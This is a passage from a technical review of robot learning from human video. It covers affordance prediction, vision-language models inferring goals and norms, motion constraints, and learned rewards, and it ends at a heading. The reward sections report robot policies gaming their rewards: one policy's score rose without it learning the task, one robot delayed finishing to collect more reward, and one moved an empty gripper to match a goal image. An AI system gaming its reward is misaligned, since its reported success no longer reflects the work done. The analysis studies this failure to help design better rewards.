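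Nobody has to mark the contact points by hand, because the later frames of a video can label the earlier ones. A robot will see the mug before anything touches it, so it needs to learn from pictures without a hand in the way. Each clip contains such a picture from just before contact, and the frames that follow reveal where the hand went. Xiao and colleagues turn this into training data as follows:

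1. Gemini names the action and the object, and helps to choose one frame before contact and one at contact.
2. A tracker follows points on the object between the two frames.
3. The program keeps the points that end up in the area enclosed by the thumb, index finger and middle finger.
4. It finds those points in the earlier frame, fits a set of clusters to them and takes the average of the cluster centres as the contact point.
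5. It sets the gripper's orientation from the line between the two fingers doing most of the work and the direction the palm faces.

The averaging could go wrong on some shapes. If the points cluster on opposite sides of a mug handle, their average may be in the hole. The procedure doesn't require anyone to label each new clip, though people labelled much of the data that trained the detectors.

The resulting labels also contain only positive examples. A clip of someone lifting a mug by its handle doesn't show that the rim would have been a bad place to hold it.

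### RoboPCA and VLAff

RoboPCA takes a colour image with depth, a mask of the target object and an instruction. It returns a contact pixel $(u,v)$ and an orientation for the gripper. If $z$ is the depth at that pixel, $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels, and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the image, the contact point in space is

$$x=(u-c_x)\frac{z}{f_x},\qquad y=(v-c_y)\frac{z}{f_y}.$$

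Finding the correct pixel is not enough to position a gripper when the depth estimate is poor. If a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a handle that is 60 cm away and appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre is 10 cm to the right of the camera's axis. If the depth estimate is 2 cm too large, the estimated sideways position changes by only 3 mm, but the gripper reaches 2 cm too far.

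Xiao and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 images from human video. They added random noise to the correct point and orientation and trained the model to predict that noise. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. On a real arm with a two-finger gripper, RoboPCA succeeded in 75 of 90 trials (83.3%) across nine household tasks. RAM, which retrieves a similar object from memory and transfers its contact point, succeeded in 66.7%. The paper's headline gain of 24.9% is relative; the absolute difference is about 17 percentage points. In simulation, RoboPCA averaged 64.8% on ten tasks, compared with 46.8% for the best competing method and 44.8% for VRB.

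These tests measure less than the task names suggest, because the experimenters supplied the movements the robot made after contact. RoboPCA had not learned from video that drawers slide, so "open the drawer" tested only whether the robot could take hold of the drawer in a suitable way.

VLAff also predicts the later motion. From one colour image and an instruction, it produces a heatmap of where to touch, the pose of a human hand and a path through space. It is a vision-language model trained on 204,025 episodes processed from existing egocentric datasets. It generates the path much as it would a sentence, choosing positions and angles one after another from a fixed vocabulary. At run time, the program finds the peak of the heatmap, uses depth to place that point in space, and attaches the hand pose and path to it. It then converts the hand pose into a pose for the gripper.

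Across five tasks in real kitchens, VLAff succeeded in 34 of 50 trials, or 68%. VidBot, an earlier system that learned 3D motion from human video, succeeded in 26, and VRB in 14. VLAff's lead of eight over VidBot could be partly luck, and four of those eight came from picking up a kettle, which VidBot never managed. In simulation, VidBot was slightly ahead, with 85% to VLAff's 83%.

Most of VLAff's failures began with a wrong first direction. That direction comes from a second, general-purpose vision-language model, which gives a coarse description such as "towards the camera". The program generates several paths and selects one that avoids collisions and agrees with this direction. So although VLAff learned from millions of labelled movements, it still relies on a model trained mainly on other data to decide which way a lid or door should move.

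### Heatmaps, grasps and paths

| Representation | Where it works well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2D heatmap | Cluttered scenes, and objects with several good places to hold | Depth, angle of approach and later motion |
| Contact point with gripper orientation | Handles and tools that need a particular angle | Later motion |
| 3D path of the hand or object | Doors, lids and pouring | Force, and often any change in the object's shape |

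The heatmap seems to matter most. Oh and colleagues had a real robot learn to open a fridge by trial and error, rewarding it for following VLAff's predictions. Without the heatmap, the robot never succeeded, however long it practised. Removing the hand pose mattered much less, which they attribute to the differences between a hand and a gripper. This was a single task in which most of the difficulty is finding the handle, so the heatmap might not matter most for pouring.

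Heatmaps can be useful even when they are quite inaccurate. On held-out video scenes, VLAff's maps overlapped the reference maps on only 12% of the area covered by either. LISA, a segmentation model that tends to mark whole objects, scored 11%. Part of the disagreement may be harmless, because the person in the video touched only one of several suitable places. The robot also uses only the peak of the map, and a blurred map can still have its peak on the handle.

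RoboPCA's results are better evidence for predicting the grasp. When Xiao and colleagues kept RoboPCA's contact points but took the orientation from AnyGrasp, a general grasp-finding program, average success on five simulated tasks fell from 60.8% to 49.6%, and success at opening a microwave fell from 32% to 8%. RoboPCA and VLAff represent the grasp differently, which may explain why this seems inconsistent with the fridge result. RoboPCA's labels reduce the hand to an orientation that a gripper can copy, while VLAff predicts every joint of a human hand and converts it later, including joints in fingers the robot doesn't have.

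The argument for 3D paths is mainly geometric. When a person pulls a drawer straight towards a head-worn camera, the handle grows in the image but hardly moves across it, so an arrow in the image can't represent the pull. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Actron3D*, instead track points on the object in three dimensions. For each pair of frames they find the single shift and rotation $T$ that best carries the points $p_n$ from one to the next:

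$$T_t^*=\arg\min_T\sum_n w_n\,\lVert p_{n,t+1}-T\,p_{n,t}\rVert^2.$$

The weights $w_n$ favour points near where the robot grasps the object. The robot then makes its gripper follow the same motion. With two or three demonstration videos per task, this method raised average success across 13 tasks by 14.9 percentage points over earlier methods. It assumes that the object is rigid, because a single shift and rotation cannot describe motion such as a shirt being folded. Other developers use the motion of tracked points as a reward, or train policies directly on hand paths.

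### When affordances make human video useful

A developer could skip explicit affordances and let a large model learn from raw video. *AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice more directly than most. The model takes half a second of video and an instruction, and predicts the next 1.2 seconds of images together with the robot's actions. The full version also predicts maps that mark the relevant object and the region to interact with. Human video trains only the part of the model that predicts images and maps, while robot data also trains the part that predicts actions.

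They trained versions with and without the maps, and with and without more than 300 hours of human video. Average success on 24 simulated household tasks was:

| Training targets | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| Images and affordance maps | 63.7% | 69.4% |

Human video slightly hurt the model that predicted only images but clearly helped the one that also predicted maps. Each figure averages three training runs that differed by about a percentage point, so this difference is unlikely to be noise. A plausible explanation is that much of what a model learns from predicting raw images concerns sleeves, skin and camera shake, while predicting maps focuses its training on things a robot also has to deal with. The first 60% of the human video added only 1.5 points and the remaining 40% added 4.2, so the developers might have abandoned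 the approach after a smaller trial.

You et al. built these maps from annotations of objects and interactions already in the datasets, so adding human video also added human labelling. Whether automatically extracted labels would work as well is still an open question, and it matters a great deal for anyone hoping to use 100,000 hours of unlabelled video.

AffordanceWAM scored 69.4% on the same simulated benchmark, compared with 67.1% for Cosmos Policy, a robot policy adapted from a video model, but it used 300 demonstrations per task while Cosmos Policy used 50. The real-robot comparison was fairer because both systems used 50 demonstrations per task. AffordanceWAM's lead was much larger there, at 74.7% to 42.7% on five basic tasks.

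### A good grip for a hand can be a bad one for a gripper

Treating an affordance as a property of the object alone leaves out the animal, which was half of Gibson's idea. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, collected 3D models of 2,137 objects and found where a simulated gripper could touch each one to grasp, push, drag or lean it. Annotators then painted where a person would touch the same objects for the same actions. The human regions were larger and overlapped poorly with the robot's. The shared area ranged from about a third of the two regions combined to less than a fifth, depending on how strictly the researchers defined the robot's region.

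ART is a network that predicts a contact map for the gripper from the object's shape, the painted human region and the action. Tests on a real arm covered 12 objects and four kinds of action, with ten trials of each combination. Using the human regions directly gave 58.3% success, less than the 70.8% from a version of ART that never saw them. The full version of ART reached 86.5%.

Human contacts still helped after the network translated them. On the four objects missing from the training data, success was about 89% with the human regions and 59% without them. On the eight objects in the training data, the difference was only eight percentage points. Knowing where people touch things seems to help most when the robot has no experience of its own with that kind of object.

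People painted these regions on 3D models, so the experiment doesn't measure errors in extracting contacts from video. A system using extracted contacts would have to handle those errors as well as the translation to a gripper. The translation also has to be learned again for each kind of gripper, using simulated or real robot trials, which limits how far human video can replace robot data.

### What the person wants now

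Knowing a kitchen knife's affordances perfectly would still not reveal what someone wanted to do with it. The handle is a good place to hold the knife both for cutting a carrot and for washing the blade. But someone handing the knife over might hold the blunt back of the blade so that the other person can take the handle.

Where a person touches an object is evidence of their goal, but usually weak evidence, because most footage shows usual contacts, which suit many goals. Suppose that people who pick up a knife want to cut 80% of the time, wash it 15% of the time and hand it over 5% of the time, and that they take it by the handle in 98%, 90% and 30% of those cases and by the blade otherwise. By Bayes' rule, seeing a hand on the handle raises the probability of cutting only from 80% to 84%, while seeing a hand on the blade raises the probability of a handover from 5% to 53%.

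RoboPCA, VLAff and AffordanceWAM use a language instruction to narrow the possibilities. The instruction can specify which object to use. In AffordanceWAM's real-world tests, the robot had to select objects by category, colour or shape. It succeeded in 86.7% of trials with the carrot and 66.7% with the spatula, compared with 40% and 26.7% for Cosmos Policy. An instruction can also specify part of a scene. Actron3D uses a multimodal language model to select the stored demonstration that best fits the request, so "open the *top* drawer" and "open the *bottom* drawer" can lead to different motions.

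It is less clear that language makes these systems distinguish between purposes for the same object. RoboPCA's tests include opening and closing the same kinds of drawer and microwave, but a model could do well on both while ignoring the verb, because it could usually infer the action from whether the drawer or microwave was already open. A more demanding test would show the model one picture of a knife on a chopping board and ask it separately to cut the carrot, wash the knife and pass the knife to someone. If the predicted contact and path barely changed, the instruction would only be helping the model find the knife.

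The wording matters too, because "Pick up the knife" fits all three purposes, and many short descriptions of video clips are no more specific. If an operator types the full purpose, the system no longer has to infer it from the person's behaviour. An affordance model can then help with the movement, but it doesn't identify what the person in the video was trying to do.

These representations capture constraints less well, because they concentrate on what the person touched. In the coffee clip, the hand touches the cup but never the laptop, so a contact map wouldn't mark the laptop. A recovered 3D path would include the detour but not the reason for it. VLAff's collision check wouldn't restore the constraint either, because it rejects paths that pass through solid objects, and a path above the keyboard passes through empty air.

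## Asking vision-language models what a person wants and which norms apply

The most direct way to use a vision-language model is to show it the video and ask what the person wants, or what would be proper to do. This needs no robot and no extra training, and the model can name the laptop as a hazard even though nobody in the coffee clip touches it. What would be proper depends on *norms*, the expectations people share about how to behave, but what the person wants is specific to that person. A model could correctly describe every norm about coffee and desks and still give the wrong reason for why this person took the long way round.

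### Recognising a goal and naming one

WAGIBench, a test from Meta, measures how well models can guess what someone wearing smart glasses wants a digital assistant to do. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 participants acting out 165 scripts, producing 3,477 clips. In one script, the person puts an item in a recycling bin while another sits in front of them, and the correct goal is to look up whether the second item can be recycled. Because the clips are scripted, the correct goal for each is known, which is not the case for ordinary footage.

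In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between the correct goal and three goals from other clips. When the wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. Models did much worse when they had to write the goal themselves. GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the full set, scored only 55% for producing relevant goals, with half marks for borderline answers.

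Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 88% of the full set. It would get the same score if it could identify the right goal 84% of the time and guessed among the four options otherwise. That 84% is still far above 55%. The options help mainly because one of them is the right goal. A model that would never produce recycling as a goal can still select it as a better fit for the clip than a search for memory techniques. The smallest Qwen model tested chose correctly 72% of the time but scored 25% when writing its own goals. A robot watching someone at a desk has no list of options, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

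We can learn little about physical tasks even from these scores. About two thirds of the goals are searches, and the rest include reminders, messages and shopping, so none is a physical outcome like a cup standing on a coaster. The clips also make the goals unusually clear, because participants acted out cues chosen to reveal them. The researchers then cut 155 hours of acceptable recordings to 29, mostly by removing off-script material.

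### Physical goals before the outcome appears

A recording of a finished task can reveal the goal because the last frame shows the result, such as a cup on a coaster. To prevent this in *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) divided 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 short steps and stopped each clip just before the result became visible. Models had to write what the person was trying to do, why the step mattered and what would come next. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched a human-written reference.

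On 320 steps that people also attempted, people averaged 70.7 and the best model 53.8. The task was partly difficult in itself, since people saw several reasonable next actions in a third of the steps. But the model also scored well below people on the immediate goal, at 59.7 compared with 78.3. When Pan and colleagues let four models see the outcome, their average score for the immediate goal rose from 49.8 to 57.6. Some of a model's success on complete clips therefore probably comes from recognising the outcome.

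Their most worrying finding for anyone interested in constraints is that shuffling the frames made no significant difference to the scores of three of the four models, and three did better with only the last frame than with the whole clip. In the coffee clip, the last frame would show a hand lowering a cup towards a coaster. That is enough to name the goal, but the detour is already over, so a model that relies on this frame has no evidence that the person avoided anything. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage lowered the scores, though this may be partly because the models always received 16 frames, so more history left fewer frames for the current step.

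Failing to see what is in a video doesn't seem to be the main problem for vision-language models. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly, compared with an average of 91% for people. For 200 of the questions, the researchers added a simpler one about something the model had to see to answer the original, such as whether an object was present. Six of seven models got at least 70% of the simpler questions right, and each did at least 32 percentage points better on them than on the originals.

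The most common errors were losing track of what happened where and when (29%) and confusing viewpoints (24%). Either could lead to a wrong inference about the laptop, because a head-worn camera can make a cup passing behind the screen look much like one passing over it.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, and the scores have probably risen. The shuffled-frame test is worth repeating on any new model, because a higher score alone doesn't show that the model has begun to use the order of events.

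### Failed attempts

When an attempt fails, the video never shows the intended outcome, as in Meltzoff's dumbbell experiment with infants. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) gave GPT-5 six videos of people failing at tasks such as jumping onto a box or doing a handstand. GPT-5 inferred the intended result, wrote three candidate rewards for it and estimated when the attempt began to go wrong. A simulated humanoid robot then learned to copy the person's motion until about that point while pursuing the reward throughout. Other systems have a model score progress directly instead of writing a reward.

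The robot succeeded in every trial at kicking a football into a goal and walking along a log, and in 99% of trials at kicking a target. It managed the box jump 76% of the time, the handstand 56% and the backflip 42%. With the reward but without the person's motion, it never succeeded at any of the six tasks. So the robot needed the person's motion as well as the goal, even when the demonstration had failed.

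This is encouraging, but the goals were not very ambiguous. When someone runs up to a football in front of a goal, there is little doubt about what they want. Idrees and Choi also had a safeguard that most developers would lack. They wrote the success criteria by hand, trained the robot on each of GPT-5's three rewards and kept the one that led to the most success. If one reward had described the wrong outcome, this selection would probably have eliminated it. A developer with 100,000 hours of unlabelled video can't write a success criterion for each clip, and writing one requires already knowing the goal.

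### Asking what would be proper

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell what someone ought to do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The model must choose the best of five actions and then the best justification for it. In this clip, the best action is to get to dry ground first.

A vision-language model wrote the first draft of the questions. For each Ego4D clip, it produced one correct action with a justification, and three wrong pairs. It made the wrong pairs by changing details of the situation so that each wrong action would suit a slightly different scene. The fifth option was "none". Language models then helped filter out implausible answers and questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled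 any disagreements. They rejected 58% of the initial samples and kept 1,853 questions from 1,077 clips.

People got both the action and the justification right 92% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 54% of the time, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25%. The filtering made the questions harder than most everyday situations, so the 54% isn't an estimate of how often a model would behave properly in daily life. In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70% of the models' errors came from reasoning about norms and less than a quarter from perception. Most often the models misjudged which actions were acceptable, but among the stronger models a larger share of errors came from deciding which of two conflicting norms should take priority.

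Models also tend to choose actions they see someone doing in the video. In a pilot on 543 of these questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added one more answer option. When this was a random action from another video, models chose it about 10% of the time. When it was an action visible in the same clip, one model chose it 35% of the time and another 52%, and their accuracy fell by 15 and 30 percentage points. This is a problem for learning from human video, because some of what people do in it is not what a robot should do.

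Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it either. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on planning actions in 550 simulated scenes. The instruction gave an ordinary goal, such as getting across a road, and left out the relevant norm, such as using the crosswalk. It was always possible to reach the goal with or without following the norm. The models reached the goal in 67% of trials but followed the norm in only 25%. When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 64%, so the models could often follow a norm they hadn't applied unprompted.

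The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Added to the goal and the image | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing what was already visible helped almost as much as stating the rule. The planner could apparently apply the norm without being told it, but failed to recognize that the scene called for it. This comparison is a little generous, because a person wrote the descriptions, and mentioning a crosswalk already hints at the answer. When a small trained model wrote the hints instead, compliance was 50%.

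Rezaei and colleagues had more success with retrieval. They gave GPT-4o five solved examples from situations like the one in the question, and its score rose from 40% to 49%. Five random examples raised it only to 41%. Their result probably differs from Zhao and colleagues' because a solved example shows how a norm applies to a particular kind of scene, while a planner given a general norm has to work that out.

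### From a rule to a limit on motion

"Don't carry water over the laptop" is still only a sentence, and a robot arm needs a limit it can calculate. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built an early system that makes this conversion for almost exactly the coffee problem:

1. The system builds a 3D map from depth images and labels each object.
2. It asks GPT-4o whether the held object would be unsafe above, below, around or in other positions relative to each object in the scene. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It also asks where the robot should take extra care and whether it may rotate what it is holding.
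3. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits smooth shapes around both sets. This creates a forbidden column over the laptop.
4. A filter checks each movement command, 45 times a second, and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

The filter uses a number $h$ that is positive outside the column, zero at its edge and negative inside. It permits only movements for which

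$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ is changing and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The gripper can approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it can't go any further in. "Extra care" is a smaller $\alpha$. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced $h^2$ with $h^2/4$, so the robot could approach at only a quarter of the speed from the same position.

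When people steered the arm as it carried a cup of water around a laptop and books, it broke at least one limit 59% of the time without a filter, 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions, and never with the full filter. The filter doesn't seem to slow people down. In a separate bottle-moving task, they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it.

That perfect score means the robot obeyed GPT-4o's limits, which could be wrong. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of those the researchers had listed, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were on the list. The researchers had also used this set to adjust the prompt, so performance on new scenes could be worse. When asked for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found only 78% of them, and only 29% of its output was correct. The limit on tilting is weaker than the others because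 the filter penalises rotation without forbidding it.

In *Beyond the End-Effector*, Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) have a robot use its forearm or wrist for a second task while its gripper is busy, such as lifting the handle of a coffee machine while holding a cup of water. The robot learns the contact motion from ten recordings of a bare human hand, and GPT-5.5 writes the constraints from the task description and an image of the scene. Each constraint either keeps part of the robot pointing within a set angle of a given direction or keeps it inside a region, and the planner rejects any path that breaks a constraint. Because unnecessary constraints can leave the robot with no way to do its task, the researchers prompt GPT-5.5 for the smallest sufficient set, with one constraint as the default.

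With these constraints, the robot succeeded in 78% of 40 trials, compared with 33% for a system that learned the pose of one fixed part of the arm. Both systems planned under the constraints in the same way, so the improvement came mostly from letting the robot choose which part of the arm makes contact. A separate audit of 100 outputs from GPT-5.5 is better evidence about the constraints. It found 94 correct, six too strict and none too loose. When a constraint was too strict, the planner returned no plan, which is much less harmful than a spill.

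The audit was easier than discovering a constraint from scratch, since GPT-5.5 was mainly translating requirements in the task description. A tilt limit also passed if it was within a factor of two of the reference, which was 25 degrees for the cup. A straight-sided cup 8 cm wide will spill at 25 degrees if the water is within about 1.9 cm of the rim ($4\tan 25^\circ\approx1.9$), even if the robot holds it still. GPT-5.5 chose the right kind of limit, but the right number depends on how full the cup is. Planning also took about 35 seconds, mostly waiting for GPT-5.5, so the robot couldn't rewrite its constraints this way if someone moved the laptop while it was carrying the cup.

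### The usual person and this person

The best reason to ask a language model is that it can supply rules that videos do not show. People seldom put metal cups in microwaves, so kitchen footage contains little evidence of what happens when they do, but Brunke and colleagues' filter stopped a robot from doing it. Inferring constraints from behaviour works only if the recordings include moments when people would have been tempted to break the rule. A language model does not need such recordings, and Brunke and colleagues did not show theirs any people.

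This is also the method's main weakness. The earlier calculation for the cup used a prior probability of 0.1 that the person was avoiding the laptop, and a language model's general knowledge might justify a much higher one. But a prior should change when the person's behaviour contradicts it. If the laptop is broken and its owner has been using it as a tray, a model may still report that the owner is keeping liquids away from it, because most people would.

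A developer can check for this with two clips of the same desk, one in which the person carries the cup around the laptop and one in which they carry it straight over. The developer asks the model what the person is taking care to avoid. If it answers "spilling coffee on the laptop" both times, its answer is based on the objects on the desk and not on how the person moved. None of the tests above includes such a pair, although the single-frame results give some reason to expect models to fail.

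The rule most people follow may still be the right one for the robot. Someone who carries coffee over their own laptop might not want a robot to take the same risk, so going around is a sensible default. General knowledge is a worse guide to matters of taste, such as which shelf the mugs belong on. It can also reflect the views of a narrow group. All of Rezaei and colleagues' annotators were from the United States, for example, and expectations about privacy or personal space differ elsewhere.

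These are good reasons to record where each constraint came from. If "keep the cup away from the laptop" came from a language model and the video shows the owner doing the opposite, the developer can find the conflict and ask the owner about it. The conflict would go unnoticed if the system had merged both sources into one list of rules.

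## Turning human video into a reward

A vision-language model can state the goal of the coffee clip in a sentence, but a robot that learns by practice needs a number for each attempt, and preferably for each moment of the attempt. Developers can train a reward on video to supply these numbers. The robot then works out its own movements, so the embodiment gap matters less. But practice also steers the robot towards any mistake that scores well. The most damaging error in a learned reward is therefore a *false positive*, a high score for a failed attempt.

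### Success classifiers

The simplest learned reward judges only whether an attempt succeeded. A network called a success classifier takes the images $o_1,\dots,o_T$ of an attempt and the instruction $\ell$, and estimates the probability that the robot did the task. The robot receives one reward at the end:

$$r_T=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_\theta(\text{success}\mid o_{1:T},\ell)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

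A success classifier works as a reward only if false positives are very rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts, and the classifier recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. On average it will accept 4.75 successes and 4.75 failures, so half of the reward goes to failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgements. The policy's reward rose during training, but it never learned to do the task.

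A robot learns little from even correct judgements if it almost never succeeds. In *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot practised folding clothes with a success-or-failure reward. After 90 practice attempts, it had improved from 2 successes in 30 trials to only 7, because it hardly ever completed all three stages of the fold by chance.

Rewards that give partial credit can help robots learn. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model for three simulated tasks. Robots trained with a learned progress score did almost as well as those trained with the simulator's own success signal, and much better than those trained with a learned success score.

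### Counting the frames that are left

Video offers partial credit without any labelling, because the later frames of a successful clip are usually closer to the finished task. A *temporal-distance reward* relies on this order. It charges one point per frame, so the value of a frame is minus the number of frames still to come:

$$V(o_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(-1)=-(T-t).$$

The best-known example is VIP (Value Implicit Pre-training), which Ma and colleagues released in 2022. VIP learned from egocentric video to turn each image $o$ into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, so that the distance between two lists reflects how far apart in time the images are. The developer supplies a picture $g$ of the finished task, and the robot's current image $o$ gets the score $-\lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert$.

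The method assumes that the person never wastes a frame. Take a cup delivery that lasts 150 frames, or five seconds, so that frame 60 has the value −90. Now suppose that the person stops at frame 60 for another 30 frames to answer a question. Every earlier frame is now 30 frames further from the end:

$$V'(o_t)=-(T+30-t)=V(o_t)-30\quad\text{for every } t \text{ before the pause.}$$

The value at the start of the clip falls from −150 to −180, although the cup, the desk and the person's goal are the same. Frames after the pause keep their old values.

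During the pause, the same picture appears 31 times with labels running from −120 to −90, and a network that minimises squared error will give it the average, −105. The frame just before the pause has the label −121 and the frame just after it −89. If the robot's reward is the rise in value at each step, it will earn 16 points for reaching the pose in which the person stopped and another 16 for leaving it, compared with 1 point for an ordinary frame.

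Averaging over many clips reduces the effect of accidental pauses, but it doesn't help when people have a reason to be slow. At half a metre per second, the 1.4-metre detour around the laptop takes 84 frames and the 1-metre route over it takes 60. In a collection that contains both, the start of the careless route gets a value of −60, which is better than the detour's −84. Slowing down because a cup is full lowers the value in the same way. A temporal-distance reward therefore tends to penalize precautions that take time.

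### Predicting how objects move

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, avoid long-run values altogether. They ask only how the objects would move next if a person were doing the task, and reward the robot for producing similar motion. Their method works as follows:

1. They collect clips from two egocentric datasets, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, whose labels match the task, such as opening a microwave.
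2. Existing models outline the objects that matter for the task and track a grid of 32 by 32 points through each clip.
3. The program subtracts the average motion of the background points, which removes most of the camera's own movement.
4. A network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. Its inputs are recent images, the current points and how far through the clip the frame comes.
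5. After each robot attempt, the program tracks points on the same objects and compares their motion with the prediction.

If $\Delta\hat p_i$ is the predicted shift of point $i$ and $\Delta p_i$ the observed one, the reward for that moment is

$$r_t=\sum_i\max\left(\frac{\Delta\hat p_i\cdot\Delta p_i}{\lVert\Delta\hat p_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta p_i\rVert},\;0\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart, in which case the formula replaces it with 0. Three points on a cloth might give these values:

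| Point | Predicted shift in pixels | Observed shift | Cosine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 8 / (4 × 2) = 1 | 1 |
| Middle | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Far edge | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | −2 / (2 × 1) = −1 | 0 |

The total is 1.6. The corner gets the maximum score although it moved only half as far as predicted, because the reward depends only on direction. An object that doesn't move gets no reward. A person's hesitation in a training clip can distort the prediction for that moment but not for all the frames before it. Verghese and Atkeson also discard training frames in which no point moves by more than half a pixel.

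Their first version of the reward unexpectedly encouraged the robot to delay finishing the task. On the robot, the score for each step ran from 0 to 1 (the cloth above would get 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53). Completing the task ended the attempt, so the robot kept handling the objects to collect more reward. At 0.8 per step, for example, finishing at step 20 earns 16 points, while continuing until step 50 earns 40. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from every step's reward, which changes these totals to −4 and −10 and makes finishing early the better choice. Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior scores best when the robot's actions affect how long an attempt lasts, but not when all attempts are the same length.

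### Motion reward against VIP on a real robot

In the real-robot tests, each run began with a policy trained on 10 teleoperated demonstrations. Verghese and Atkeson froze this policy and trained a second one to make limited corrections to its movements, which kept practice close to behaviour that already partly worked. Each run had 100 practice attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half in total. The researchers did three runs for each task and reward, and tested each run's final policy 20 times.

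| | Open a microwave | Fold a cloth | Wipe a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion reward | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Starting policy | 45% | 45% | 40% |

On average, practising with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks, but results varied a lot between runs. On the microwave task, the reported averages and spreads imply individual runs of 100%, 70% and 60% with the motion reward and 60%, 10% and 0% with VIP, so one VIP run did improve on the starting policy. Learning to wipe the counter was unstable with both rewards because the starting policy was sensitive to small differences in how the researchers reset the scene.

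Much of VIP's trouble seems to come from false positives, where it rewards failed attempts. In one microwave attempt, the gripper missed the handle but still pulled back. VIP gave the attempt a moderate reward, apparently because the arm went through roughly the right motions. The motion reward was zero because the microwave had not moved. In the cloth task, the goal picture showed the gripper above two stacked corners of the folded cloth. One robot trained with VIP learned to skip the first corner, move its empty gripper straight to the opposite one and stop there, which matched the gripper's position in the picture but left the cloth unfolded.

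The comparison isn't entirely fair to VIP. VIP is one general model that accepts any goal picture, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a new predictor for each task, which took 12 to 48 hours on two graphics cards. To find out how much of the gain comes from predicting motion, they would need to train a temporal-distance model on the same clips with the same object outlines. The outlines need to match because removing them made the reward noisier and slowed a simulated robot's learning.

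A poor reward also matters less when the robot practises more. In simulation, where robots practised for 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, VIP did about as well as the motion reward at opening a cabinet, but not at opening a microwave.

In principle, the motion reward could capture the detour around the laptop. Seen from above, a 1.4-metre detour between points 1 metre apart is roughly two legs at 45 degrees to the straight line. If the predictor expects the detour and the cup sets off straight towards the laptop, its direction differs from the prediction by 45 degrees, so the reward per step is $\cos 45^\circ\approx0.71$ instead of 1.

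But the predictor minimises squared error, so it tends to predict the average of the motions it has seen. If half the people in the training clips pass to the left of the laptop and half to the right, the average points straight across the keyboard. The straight path would then earn a reward of 1, and either detour would earn 0.71. A diffusion model might avoid this because it can represent several possible motions instead of their average. Verghese and Atkeson tried one and found its predictions more accurate, but decided it was too slow.

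### General reward models

A developer with hundreds of tasks can use a general reward model to avoid training a reward for each. The model takes an instruction and a video of any attempt, and returns a score. Developers usually make such a model by fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot recordings, sometimes with human video added.

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward, a model that gives a whole attempt a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers had to create failures, partly by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained the smaller of their two models without any of these artificial failures, its average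 error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models they tested.

They then used the larger model to train a real robot, and compared it with a person scoring the attempts and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about physical scenes:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
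| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The results are encouraging for simple tasks, but the scoring guide that produced the artificial failures covers only the final state, so carrying a coffee cup over the laptop would not affect the score.

### Learning from failed attempts

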